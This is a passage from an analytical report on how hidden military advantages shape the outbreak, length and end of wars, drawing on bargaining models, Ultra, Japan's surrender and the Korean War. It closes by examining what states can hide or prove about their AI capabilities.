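- **Low cost.** The small power will probably arm either way, so at least some opportunists would rather know whether it has succeeded.

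Ambiguity can reduce arming and still make war more likely. Suppose half of the possible leaders are doves, 30% are opportunists and 20% are hawks, and a programme succeeds 80% of the time. With full openness, the small power ends up armed 80% of the time and the risk of attack is 26%. For some values of the model's other parameters, ambiguity cuts the chance that it is armed to 44% but raises the risk of attack to 40%. Doubt deters only because the small power might be armed, so more opportunists attack when arming becomes rarer.

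If opportunists range evenly from barely tempted to strongly tempted, as this example assumes, ambiguity raises the risk of attack whenever it reduces arming. The result can change if most opportunists are barely tempted. With 50% doves, 10% hawks, 40% opportunists (seven in eight of them only slightly tempted) and a cheaper programme, ambiguity reduces arming by the same amount but lowers the risk of attack from 18% to 15%. Baliga and Sjöström describe the same trade-off from the small power's side, where doubt holds back weakly tempted opportunists, but strongly tempted ones sometimes attack a state whose weapons, if visible, would have deterred them.

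Talks can help if opportunists demand inspections while doves make conciliatory statements that encourage the small power not to arm. But hawks also make conciliatory statements, because they want an unarmed victim. If hawks are too common relative to doves, the small power no longer finds these statements reassuring.

A state with two enemies may have another reason to be ambiguous. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a state with one adversary that would attack it if it were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Ambiguity can be its best policy, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Saddam Hussein was in roughly this position if, as Lake thinks, he wanted Iran to fear weapons that the United States might attack him for having. According to research that Baliga and Sjöström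 cite, he rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt about its weapons, because he thought this would embolden his enemies. Such a policy can fail badly, as it did when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

Deterrence by doubt works only if the rival suspects a hidden capability, and it helps unarmed states more than armed ones. The model starts from a situation far from that of two great powers that already have nuclear weapons, though either power might be unsure whether the other has some new weapon.

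### Knowing the rival's limits

Secret knowledge about a rival can make peace easier in a way that a secret weapon cannot. A state that knows the most its rival will concede, as the United States did at the Washington naval conference, can demand slightly less. The rival accepts because it knows its own prospects, and it does not need to know how the other state chose its demand.

Most intelligence is incomplete, and *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that a little more information can be followed by a higher risk of war. In the basic game, a state makes a final demand without knowing its chance of winning a war, which it thinks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its rival knows the true chance. If C is the combined cost of war, the risk of war is 1 − C, or 80% when C is 0.2.

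Suppose the state receives one report on the military balance, perhaps from a spy or a skirmish, before making its demand. The report is good news with a probability equal to the state's true chance of winning, and bad news otherwise. After bad news, the state lowers its demand, but the risk of war is 1 − 4C², or 84% when C is 0.2. Whenever C is below a quarter, the risk after bad news is higher than with no report.

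This does not mean that hearing the bad news caused the extra danger. A bad report is more likely when the rival is strong, and a strong rival would have been more likely to refuse the original demand too. Comparing what happens when the state acts on the report with what would have happened if it had ignored it separates the two effects:

| Report | Risk of war if the state ignores it | Risk of war if the state acts on it |
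|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 96% | 84% |
| Good news | 64% | 67% |
| Average | 80% | 76% |

On average the report lowers the risk of war, because bad news prevents some wars by leading the state to demand less. The effect is smaller than one might hope because good news leads the state to demand more, which causes a few wars.

The risk of war falls to zero only as the number of reports becomes very large. With five reports and combined costs below about 0.12, there is at least a one-in-six chance that the risk after reading them will be higher than with none. Letting the state make an offer before the report arrives does not help either, because every type of rival rejects that offer.

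In a model that Arena and Wolford published in 2012, as Fey describes it, a state decides how much to arm and how much intelligence to gather, and then receives a report on its opponent's strength. The more it spends on intelligence, the more accurate the report. A state may sensibly choose to gather intelligence even though the resulting report could make war more likely than if it had gathered none. It can still gain on average, because better terms in other cases may outweigh the added danger.

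Lindsey (2016) argues in *Essays on Information and Conflict* that states often neglect to gather information about their opponents, and applies this idea of "willful ignorance" to the Iraq War. If he is right, the ability to spy does not remove uncertainty as a cause of war.

A state that privately learns its own strength can create a secret where there was none. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to find out how strong it is, for instance through a secret exercise or weapons test, before its rival makes an offer. The rival does not know whether the state has done this. Suppose the state's chance of winning could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, the disputed prize is worth 1, and war costs each side 0.1. If learning costs almost nothing, the state always learns, and the risk of war is about 33%. If learning costs more than 0.0375, the state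 never learns, both sides use the same average estimate of its chances, and there is no war.

The risk is highest just below that limit, at about 43%. The state learns its own strength less often there, but the rival also offers less, and a state that has learned it is strong is more likely to refuse. When uncertainty is much greater, learning can prevent a war. A rival that thinks the state is informed may make a low offer, which an uninformed state would reject but a state that has learned it is weak will accept.

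Intelligence about a rival lowers the risk of war most reliably when it is accurate and concerns which terms the rival will accept. Knowing where the rival's forces are unprepared may instead make a surprise attack attractive, and codebreaking during a war can change the odds of victory. The state with the intelligence must also hide what it knows. If its demands repeatedly match the most the rival will concede, the rival may suspect a leak and change its codes.

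### Backing down out of public view

Leaders who make threats in public may find it hard to retreat. Lindsey notes that voters may punish a leader for a failed bluff, and cites work by Kurizaki showing that the wish to avoid such punishment can sometimes make a private message credible. When a state has not publicized an advantage, its rival's leaders do not have to answer a public challenge and its own leaders do not have to defend a public boast.

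The political scientist Austin Carson has studied how secrecy limits wars in which outside powers intervene. *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) uses the Korean War as a case, and his book *Secret Wars* (2018) develops the argument. Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over North Korea. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019) recounts that American intelligence agencies concluded in late 1951 and early 1952 that a "de facto air war" was under way between the Soviet Union and UN forces. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved and that they were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions, but Washington did not make the Soviet role public.

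Shulsky's (2019) review of Carson's *Secret Wars* gives Carson's two reasons why rival governments stay silent about an intervention. Silence avoids stirring up hawkish opinion in either country, so leaders do not face demands to win at any cost or accept a humiliating settlement. It also lets each government show the other that it wants to keep the war limited. Even enemies may therefore treat an intervention as an "open secret" (ISSF, *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*), which both sides know about but neither acknowledges.

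American aid to Afghan insurgents followed a similar pattern. In March 1985 President Reagan approved more sophisticated weapons and the more ambitious goal of forcing a Soviet withdrawal, but his administration still concealed some of its activities to keep the war from escalating. According to an article for War on the Rocks, Carson thinks most attempts to hide such interventions fail. The governments involved know who is taking part, and the secrecy mostly keeps the public from finding out.

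Carson's evidence therefore concerns secrets that rivals share. China's hidden army in Korea was not a shared secret, because the American command did not know the force was there and so could not respond to it with restraint. A secret capability advantage would produce the benefit Carson describes only if the rival's leaders learned of it, perhaps through a private briefing, while their public did not.

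Even then, both governments must want to avoid a larger war and be able to keep the press and their own officials quiet. A state may also secretly enter a conflict that it would have avoided if it had to act openly. The Soviet Union might have sent fewer pilots to Korea, or none, if it had expected Washington to publicise their presence.

### When each mechanism holds

| How secrecy may lower the risk of war | What must be true | What reverses the effect |
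|---|---|---|
| The rival sees no reason for preventive war | The rival suspects nothing until the advantage is complete, and the holder does not press for more | Suspicion, discovery shortly before completion, or a holder that strikes before the secret leaks |
| Doubt deters an attacker | The attacker thinks the state may well be armed, and is only weakly tempted to attack | A strongly tempted attacker, or one that fears the suspected weapons enough to strike first |
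| Secret knowledge helps the holder choose acceptable terms | The knowledge is accurate and shows what the rival will accept | Partial good news that encourages larger demands, or evidence that a surprise attack would succeed |
| Leaders can back down quietly | Both governments know the facts, want to limit the conflict and can keep the public from learning them | A leak, a public boast, or a rival government that does not know about the advantage |

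## How a hidden advantage changes the length and end of a war

In the summer of 1866, Prussia and Austria fought over which of them would dominate Germany. A single battle, at Königgrätz on 3 July, settled the question, and the war ended less than two months after it began. *Logics of War* (Weisiger, 2013) compares it with the war Austria started in 1914, which looked similar at the outset but lasted more than four years and killed millions.

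A war that begins because a rival does not know about a secret capability advantage should end once the rival learns of it through fighting. How long that takes depends on how clearly battle results reveal the advantage, and on whether the rival would accept peace if it knew the truth.

### What battles reveal that words cannot

The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued in 2000 that fighting provides information that ordinary bargaining does not, because a weak state can claim to be strong but cannot win battles by claiming it. In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2003) thinks Wagner may have overstated the case, because the confusion of war makes battles hard to interpret and governments also learn from each other's offers and refusals.

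In Slantchev's model, two states fight a series of battles and take turns making settlement offers between battles. One state does not know whether its enemy is weak, moderately strong or very strong. A weak enemy can imitate a strong one in negotiations, but not for long, because it keeps losing battles. Because luck affects every battle, the results can make one of these three possibilities very unlikely without ruling it out. A refused offer can be more informative, because the enemy has chosen to endure another battle.

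In the model in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, the uninformed state first makes an offer that only a weak enemy would accept. If the enemy refuses, they fight a battle. A moderately strong enemy then proposes acceptable terms, while a very strong one deliberately asks for too much. After a second battle, the uninformed state offers terms that even a very strong enemy will accept. Slantchev (2006) corrects a mistake in the paper's proof. If the states are patient enough, a moderately strong enemy may also ask for too much and wait for a better offer, so the uninformed state learns nothing from the demand.

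In Slantchev's account, a war can end once the two sides agree on how likely the different outcomes are, even if they do not agree on who will win. A state may therefore settle while it still has some chance of victory.

Powell's 2004 article *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* models a war in which the uninformed state can make several offers between battles. According to Fearon and Jin's *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (2021), Powell found that if the state is unsure only of its enemy's costs of fighting and can make offers quickly enough, the two settle before the first battle. If it is unsure of the enemy's strength, they may have to fight at least one battle, and the state learns from both rejected offers and battle results.

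Fearon and Jin explain in their draft why doubt about strength can sustain a war for years. A state that is unsure only of its enemy's costs of fighting wants to improve its offer as soon as the enemy refuses. The enemy expects this and holds out, so the state may as well make the generous offer at once. When the state is unsure of its enemy's strength, a generous offer is riskier, because if the enemy is weak, the state would have done better to keep fighting.

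Accepting an offer can also be dangerous. If only a weak enemy would accept it, acceptance reveals weakness, and the other side may resume fighting to demand more. Weak enemies therefore refuse too. In Fearon and Jin's model, this can produce a long period in which neither side makes a serious offer, followed by a sudden settlement once fighting has revealed enough. In real wars, too, governments often hold to incompatible demands for long periods and then abruptly start serious talks.

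### How concealment slows the learning

Suppose the losing side initially puts the probability that its enemy has a secret advantage at 0.2, and settles when its estimate reaches 0.6, the threshold in the earlier bargaining example. The enemy wins each battle with probability 0.8 if it has the advantage and 0.5 if it doesn't.

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, each defeat multiplies the odds that the advantage exists by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The odds start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and must reach 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so they must grow sixfold. That takes four straight defeats, since 1.6³ is about 4.1 and 1.6⁴ is about 6.6.

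Suppose the holder masks its advantage, perhaps by using it only when its success has another plausible explanation, and so wins only 60% of its battles. Each defeat then multiplies the odds by just 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, so the losing side needs ten straight defeats.

| Straight defeats | Belief if the holder uses the advantage fully | Belief if the holder masks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
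| 4 | 0.62 (settles) | 0.34 |
| 6 | – | 0.43 |
| 8 | – | 0.52 |
| 10 | – | 0.61 (settles) |

The gap is wider when the losing side sometimes wins. Against an enemy that uses its advantage fully, one victory cancels the effect of about two defeats. With occasional victories included, the losing side takes about ten battles on average to reach 0.6 if the enemy uses its advantage fully, and roughly ninety if the enemy masks it.

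These figures assume that the losing side knows how well a masked advantage would perform. Suppose it thinks an enemy with a secret weapon would win 80% of battles. If the enemy wins six of ten battles, its belief that the enemy has the weapon falls from 0.2 to about 0.1. The masked results look more like those of an enemy without the weapon, so further fighting tends to make the mistake worse. A rival that has never imagined the weapon starts with a belief of zero, which no number of defeats can raise, so it has to blame bad luck, poor generals or traitors.

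Some advantages help a state hold out rather than win battles, and these may take even longer to recognise. Fearon and Jin point out that if strong and weak enemies are equally likely to survive a period of fighting, a state learns nothing from its enemy's survival. Even if strong enemies are more likely to survive, learning can be slow. Suppose an ordinary enemy has a 5% chance of collapsing each month and one with a hidden advantage has no chance of collapsing. The enemy would have to survive for 35 months before the other side's estimate of the chance that it has a hidden advantage rose from 20% to 60%.

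A state that masks its advantage gives up victories and may prolong the war, but masking can be worthwhile if the capability is clandestine. The defeats that would lead the rival to settle would also lead it to look for a countermeasure.

### Ultra

Ultra was the codename for intelligence that the Allies obtained in the Second World War by reading enemy ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine. The Allies let few people know about it, and commanders generally needed a cover story before acting on a deciphered message. The British often sent an aircraft over a Mediterranean supply convoy whose route they already knew, so that when they attacked, the enemy would think the aircraft had found the convoy.

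This kind of disguise required less sacrifice than the masking in the worked case. The Allies could still sink the convoy, but the Germans learned little from the sinking, because an enemy with good air reconnaissance and no codebreakers might have sunk it too.

The German navy investigated the security of its ciphers several times. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had suspicions, but the navy's experts assured him that Enigma was safe. They attributed losses to radar, to direction-finding equipment that located U-boats by their radio signals, and to spies or treachery. These explanations were plausible because the Allies did have good radar and direction-finding. In February 1942 the U-boats adopted a more complex version of Enigma, which kept Bletchley Park from reading their messages for about ten months, though the Germans still had not discovered that the Allies had broken the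 earlier version.

Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, thought Ultra had shortened the war but not won it. According to the British Academy, he thought the war would certainly have lasted a year longer without it, and perhaps two. He said that without Ultra, Rommel's army would have reached Alexandria in Egypt, and the U-boats would have caused serious shortages in Britain but not defeated it.

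Other historians give intelligence less credit. John Keegan stressed that knowing an enemy's plans helps little without the forces to defeat that enemy. Hinsley's estimate also depends on what the Allies would have done without the intelligence. They might have put more ships and aircraft into the Atlantic, and if the war in Europe had continued past the summer of 1945, they could have used atomic bombs against Germany.

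Hinsley compared the war with one in which Ultra did not exist, so his comparison does not show whether hiding Ultra delayed a settlement. It seems unlikely that it did. If the Germans had learned that the Allies were reading their ciphers, they would probably have changed the ciphers rather than asked for peace. From January 1943 the Allies were also demanding unconditional surrender, so a better-informed German government would have had no compromise to accept. Ultra is good evidence that a state can hide a capability from a rival through years of fighting, but secrecy probably shortened this war by keeping the capability useful.

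### The atomic bomb and Japan's surrender

The United States revealed the atomic bomb by destroying Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria on 9 August. A second American bomb destroyed Nagasaki the same day. Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender on 15 August.

In the worked case, the losing side's belief rises gradually because an ordinary enemy could also win any one battle. No ordinary enemy could destroy a city with one bomb, so Hiroshima was far stronger evidence of a hidden advantage than any single defeat. But Japan's leaders still did not know how many bombs the Americans had. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the navy's chief of staff, doubted that they had many more, while the army minister, Korechika Anami, passed on a captured American pilot's claim that they had a hundred. The Americans actually expected to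 have a third bomb ready later in August.

Japan's leaders knew they were losing before the United States dropped the atomic bomb. According to Shuster and Shimodaira (2020), in *Conditional Surrender*, military and political leaders on both sides began to see an American victory as inevitable by mid-1943. Reiter (2010), in *How Wars End*, dates the realisation earlier for many Japanese leaders, to the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942.

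Japan's leaders fought on because they hoped for better terms. Engelsberg Ideas' *How wars end* describes the growing appeal of a "decisive blow" that would hurt the United States enough to make it accept less than unconditional surrender. Hirohito thought it would be hard to open talks without some success in battle. This strategy relied on making an invasion too bloody for the Americans to accept. The atomic bomb undermined it because the United States could now do enormous damage without invading.

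Historians disagree about how much the atomic bomb contributed to Japan's surrender. Sadao Asada considers the bomb the decisive shock, while Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack. Japan had been asking Moscow to help negotiate a peace, and the Soviet declaration of war ended that hope. The two shocks came so close together that historians cannot use timing to separate their effects.

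Hirohito gave the public and the armed forces different reasons for surrendering. On 15 August he told the public about the new bomb and, as Shuster and Shimodaira quote him, warned that more fighting could lead to "the total extinction of human civilization." Two days later, in a message to the armed forces, he cited the Soviet attack and did not mention the bomb. He may have chosen the reason each audience would find easier to accept.

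Japan faced other pressures too. The American blockade was cutting off food and fuel, conventional bombing had burned dozens of cities, and some leaders feared unrest at home. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-18* (2021), Jeremy Yellen counts four schools of thought on how the war ended, one of which focuses on domestic politics.

The Soviet attack was also a hidden advantage that Japan discovered suddenly. In February 1945, Stalin had secretly promised the Americans and British that he would join the war against Japan within a few months of Germany's defeat. Japan's leaders did not know this and spent part of the summer seeking his help. Secrecy may therefore have delayed the surrender by allowing them to keep hoping for that help. An early announcement, however, would have given Japan time to strengthen its defences in Manchuria.

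### When both sides know the balance

A losing state that understands the balance of strength may keep fighting because it does not trust its enemy to keep a peace agreement. Reiter argues that such a state may disregard its losses and seek total victory so it can annex the enemy, occupy it or replace its government. By his count, about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended in conquest or a government imposed by the victor.

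Reiter argues that most wars stop earlier because a state loses hope of total victory, expects the cost to rise steeply, captures territory that makes the enemy less dangerous, or finds a third party to guarantee the settlement. In a review of the book, Slantchev asks why states would need to fight for these things when they could foresee the costs, divide the territory or bring in a guarantor beforehand.

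Learning more about an opponent can prolong a war. In *Information, Commitment, and War*, Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011) model a war in which one side is uncertain about its opponent and fears that the opponent will grow stronger. As the fighting makes that side more confident that its opponent will become unacceptably strong, it raises its war aims, so a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts.

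This result matters for secret weapons that are still improving. In the worked case, a rival makes peace once it believes there is a 0.6 probability that its enemy has the advantage, but the case assumes the advantage will stay the same size. If the rival concludes that its enemy has an early version of a weapon that will soon be much better, it may prefer to keep fighting while it still can.

The Korean War shows that revealing a hidden advantage can change a state's war aims without ending the war. Reiter notes that President Truman gave up the goal of conquering North Korea after China's hidden army attacked in late 1950. The front settled into a stalemate in 1951, which gave both sides a good idea of the military balance, but the war went on for two more years.

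For the last fifteen months of the Korean War, the only issue blocking a ceasefire was the treatment of prisoners of war. Reiter thinks the United States feared that returning all the Communist prisoners would strengthen the other side so much that it would break the peace. Slantchev, who reviews Reiter's book alongside one by Elizabeth Stanley, knows of no evidence for this. Stanley emphasises domestic politics, including Stalin's interest in keeping the war going until his death in March 1953. Neither explanation depends on ignorance about military strength.

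China's advantage also lasted only for the opening of its war with the Americans, because the surprise could not work again once the UN command knew the army was there. A countermeasure can also end the advantage in the worked case. If the losing side finds one after three straight defeats, its belief has reached only 0.51, so it has not yet settled. It then wins half the battles and has no reason to accept the terms that the advantage would have justified, so a hidden advantage that causes a war may not determine its outcome.

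### What the data show about the length of wars

Powell argued in 2006 that private information often explains long wars poorly. The median war between states lasts about four months, according to Weisiger, which is short enough that many wars could end because each side learns the other's strength by fighting. But the 10% of wars that are both long and intense account for 86% of battle deaths over the past two centuries.

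Weisiger tested the competing explanations on 77 observations, 52 of which ended in a settlement and 25 in conquest. He used changes in the two sides' relative capabilities before the war as a sign that one of them feared decline. A typical war settled in about three months when the change was small, but he estimates that fewer than a quarter would settle within two years when it was large.

If fighting teaches states about each other, intense fighting should lead to faster settlements. Weisiger found no statistically significant effect of this kind across all the wars. Intense wars did settle sooner when the earlier shift in power was small, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level. His results favour commitment problems as the explanation for the longest and deadliest wars, while leaving a role for information in shorter ones. His measure of visible capabilities misses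 hidden weapons, however, as do the statistical studies of how wars begin.

Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, studied individual battles in twentieth-century wars and found that the chance of a war ending rose over the first 30 to 40 days of battle, fell for a long period, and rose again in the longest wars. If each day of battle brought the two sides' estimates closer together, the chance should have kept rising. Ramsay thinks the pattern fits a process in which states that were bluffing drop out early, leaving those determined to fight. That would make early fighting more informative about resolve than about strength.

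Ramsay also tested whether an unusually one-sided battle makes peace more likely. His main analysis found no statistically significant effect, perhaps because leaders attribute a single surprising result to luck. His data leave out naval battles and mostly cover wars involving Western powers and Israel. A one-sided battle is also a much weaker signal than an atomic explosion.

Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, used new data on when soldiers died in each war. He found that settlement became more likely after extensive fighting, and that countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting did not have this effect. The worked case would predict this if most battles are weak evidence and leaders need many of them to change their minds.

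Some leaders never do. Weisiger found that new leaders with no political ties to those in power at the start of a war were more likely to take office when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it, especially in autocracies.

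## What a state can hide about its AI, and what it could prove

Advanced AI, meaning AI strong enough to shift the balance of power, needs large buildings full of chips, which a rival can see. The algorithms that run on those chips, the models that a company has not released and the military uses of those models are much easier to hide. (A model is the trained program that answers questions or carries out tasks.)

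### What outsiders can measure

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of foreign data centres from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units on each building, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. One group of buildings had so few that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four others had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around moving fans suggested that equipment inside was running.

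Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips filled the buildings, and estimated that the site's working capacity was equivalent to 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, and the technology news site TechSpot reports that estimates from cooling equipment can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. Even the top of the range would be about 12% of Colossus 2.

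Satellite images can also correct what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between the images and the announcements for sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis.

The supply of parts limits how many chips a country could hide. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. China is therefore unlikely to amass enough Chinese-made chips in secret to reverse the American lead in computing power.

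It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to list more than 500 machines, but the list does not show what their users run on them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which requires suppliers to identify their buyers.

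Better algorithms are even harder to detect. If Huawei's engineers learned to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power, Horinger could do the work of a site with 70% of Colossus 2's capacity and would look the same from above. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, warns that an advance made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see. Past breakthroughs in military science usually needed many people and a lot of money, which gave rivals some warning, but AI may remove that warning.

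### What companies and governments keep back

Leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. Outsiders sometimes learn that such a model exists only when its developer publishes a result, such as a mathematical proof, that no public model had produced.

A US executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026. But it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026) adds that the big companies had read the rules, but most open-source developers had not.

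In November the Trump administration declined to produce key documents about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project in September, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

A foreign government therefore knows that Washington has a way to examine new models, but not what Washington looks for or has found. It has reason to be suspicious but cannot make a firm estimate. The order also concerns models that companies plan to release. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers models that a laboratory keeps for its own use.

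### Existence, size and use

An AI lead may be secret because the rival does not know a capability exists. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, think surprises of this kind have become less likely because so much research takes place in the open. That is persuasive for AI in general, since every great power knows the others are working on it, but less so for a particular method of attacking a network, which a few people could find and keep to themselves.

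More often the rival will know about the technology but misjudge the size of the lead. Langan Riekhof and Lin call the Chinese model DeepSeek a strategic shock to American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. They also note that the first Soviet atomic bomb came at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected. In both cases the United States knew that its rival was working on the technology.

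A rival may also know how good a model is but not know what an army can do with it. Hobbyists flew small camera drones for years before soldiers in Ukraine used them to direct artillery and drop grenades. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes China's policy of "military-civil fusion" as speeding technologies such as AI to the armed forces. Foreign analysts have reason to think a good commercial model will reach the Chinese army, but they may not see what the army does with it.

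### When the holder does not know its own lead

The bargaining models mostly assume that a state knows its own strength, but with AI it may not. Segal notes that the laboratories hold most of the knowledge about what models can do, so a government may be unprepared for a breakthrough by one of its own companies.

The laboratories may not know everything their models can do either. Pruet and colleagues point out that models can now solve many problems by using more computing power to reason, including problems they fail when they answer quickly. A test that allows little reasoning can therefore miss an ability the model already has.

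Even when a model has been well tested, its effect on a war is uncertain. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mostly on how well militaries absorb it. He compared an army that cannot absorb it to a dinner guest whose "jaw is wired shut" at a feast.

States also cannot rehearse some of the most important uses of AI. Fearon gives this as one reason no state could rely on AI to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025).

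Testing an AI system in secret has its own danger, because it can turn uncertainty that both sides share into private information, as in Gibilisco and colleagues' model. A government still has good reason to test, because without testing it may overestimate its strength and demand better terms than its real strength justifies.

### Which AI advantages could survive disclosure

Under the earlier formula, based on Green and Long's two tests, the average loss from disclosure is 0.3 × c × (1 − s), where c is the rival's chance of finding a countermeasure and s is the share of the loss that substitutes can make up. The 0.3 comes from assuming that each capability raises the holder's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. The values below are guesses, chosen to show how AI capabilities differ.

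| AI capability | Substitutes (s) | Rival's response (c) | Average loss from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger general model | Some (0.5) | Slow (0.2) | 0.03 |
| One AI-found method of attack | None (0) | Quick (0.9) | 0.27 |
| The same method, if the AI can find others like it | Many (0.8) | Quick (0.9) | 0.05 |
| A gain spread across planning and production | Some (0.5) | Very slow (0.1) | 0.02 |

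A general model keeps working after a rival learns about it. The rival can try to build a better one, but that takes chips, electricity and skilled people, and it was probably trying already. A state could therefore reveal how well its model performs and lose little.

An AI-found flaw in a rival's command network is a clandestine capability in the full sense, because the rival could repair it within days of learning about it. It is also the only entry in the table with a loss above 0.2, the combined costs of war in the running example, so a state that knew of the flaw and could strike by surprise would do better to attack than to reveal it.

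If the AI can keep finding such flaws, however, the state that holds it can reveal one and keep most of its advantage. That advantage lies in the ability to find flaws, which survives disclosure much better than any single flaw does. This holds only while the rival has flaws left to find, and a rival with good AI will be searching for them too.

Better planning and faster production are the least fragile of these advantages. To counter an enemy that moves supplies more efficiently, a rival has to reorganise its own forces and factories, which takes years, rather than just patch its software. But part of a planning advantage may depend on concealment. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, situations where a move looks attractive unless a player can see enough steps ahead. A rival that knows its opponent sees further may become wary of tempting moves.

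### Copying, theft and distillation

The figure for the general model assumes that disclosure does not help the rival copy it. Whether that is true depends on how the holder discloses. If the holder let a rival question its best model freely, the rival could train its own model on the outputs, a method called distillation. In that case c might rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the average loss from 0.03 to 0.09. Publishing a few results gives away far less. One reason to keep a model inside the laboratory is that rivals cannot distill it there.

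A spy can steal an AI capability by copying the trained model's file, as long as the spy's government has enough chips to run it. This danger exists whether or not the holder discloses the capability, so it weakens the case for secrecy. If a rival already has a 40% chance of stealing the model, and disclosure would raise the rival's chance of matching it to 60%, the holder loses only 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 by disclosing.

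Unnoticed theft can also make the rival the one with a secret. Suppose the rival has copied the model and the two states are evenly matched again, but the holder still puts its own chance of winning at 0.8. The gap between their estimates again rules out a deal, this time because the holder is mistaken.

Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said in a meeting, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world or mathematics. A rival with a sufficiently good AI could discover a technological secret independently, without stealing it. In Axelrod and Iliev's formula, this lowers persistence, the chance that an unused capability will still work next year. A state that expects its secret method of attack to stop working soon has more reason to use it early, or to reveal it while doing so can still win concessions.

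### Forms of proof

A state that wants to disclose an AI lead needs evidence that a weaker state could not produce. Benchmark results, which are scores on standard sets of tasks, are the easiest to publish. A rival can repeat the test if the model is on sale. Otherwise, the rival has to consider that the developer may have trained the model on the questions or reported only its best attempts. Even a genuine score in programming or mathematics is weak evidence of how a naval battle would turn out.

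A published discovery is more convincing. A difficult proof is hard to find but easy to check, so a state with weak AI could not produce one on demand. It could credit a human discovery to a machine, but it would struggle to do that repeatedly in unrelated fields. Such results should persuade a rival that the state's AI can do original research and that new weapons might follow, but they do not show that the state has built any. A state is also least likely to publish the discoveries with the most direct military value. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography years before the open literature described it, and kept it secret.

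Outside evaluators can test a model that the public cannot use, for instance by measuring how well it breaks into computer networks. Their findings are more credible than the developer's own claims, but a rival government may not trust evaluators who work in the developer's country and depend on companies there for access. The tests also establish only a minimum level of capability, because the country may have a better model that it did not show the evaluators. That is enough for a state that wants to look strong, but it cannot prove that the state has nothing more dangerous in reserve. Iraq had the same problem with weapons inspections.

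In a supervised demonstration, the rival's own experts could choose the tasks and watch the model work, much as the Union commander at Munfordville counted the Confederate guns. This would rule out most cheating on tests. But if the model broke into a replica of the rival's military network, the experts would know better than the holder whether the replica resembled the real one. The experts could also study the outputs afterward, so the holder would have to limit how many they saw.

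A private briefing could be the most persuasive proof if it revealed a flaw in the rival's own systems. The rival could check the claim itself. Gilpatric's speech worked in a similar way, because Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had. The holder could no longer exploit the flaw once the rival fixed it, and the rival might suspect that a spy had found it or that the holder had found no others. Several unrelated flaws, all new to the rival, would be harder to dismiss.

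None of these methods shows how well an army has absorbed AI. The best evidence of that is what the army does. A rival can watch large exercises and count the ships and drones that leave the factories. A gain in production will therefore become visible in time, even if the state wants to hide it, while a gain in planning may stay hidden until a war.

### Would visible progress make war less likely?

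In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. In that period, states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so they assume the worst. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. Because a long wait for AGI would prolong the danger, she favours moving quickly, provided that others can follow what is happening.

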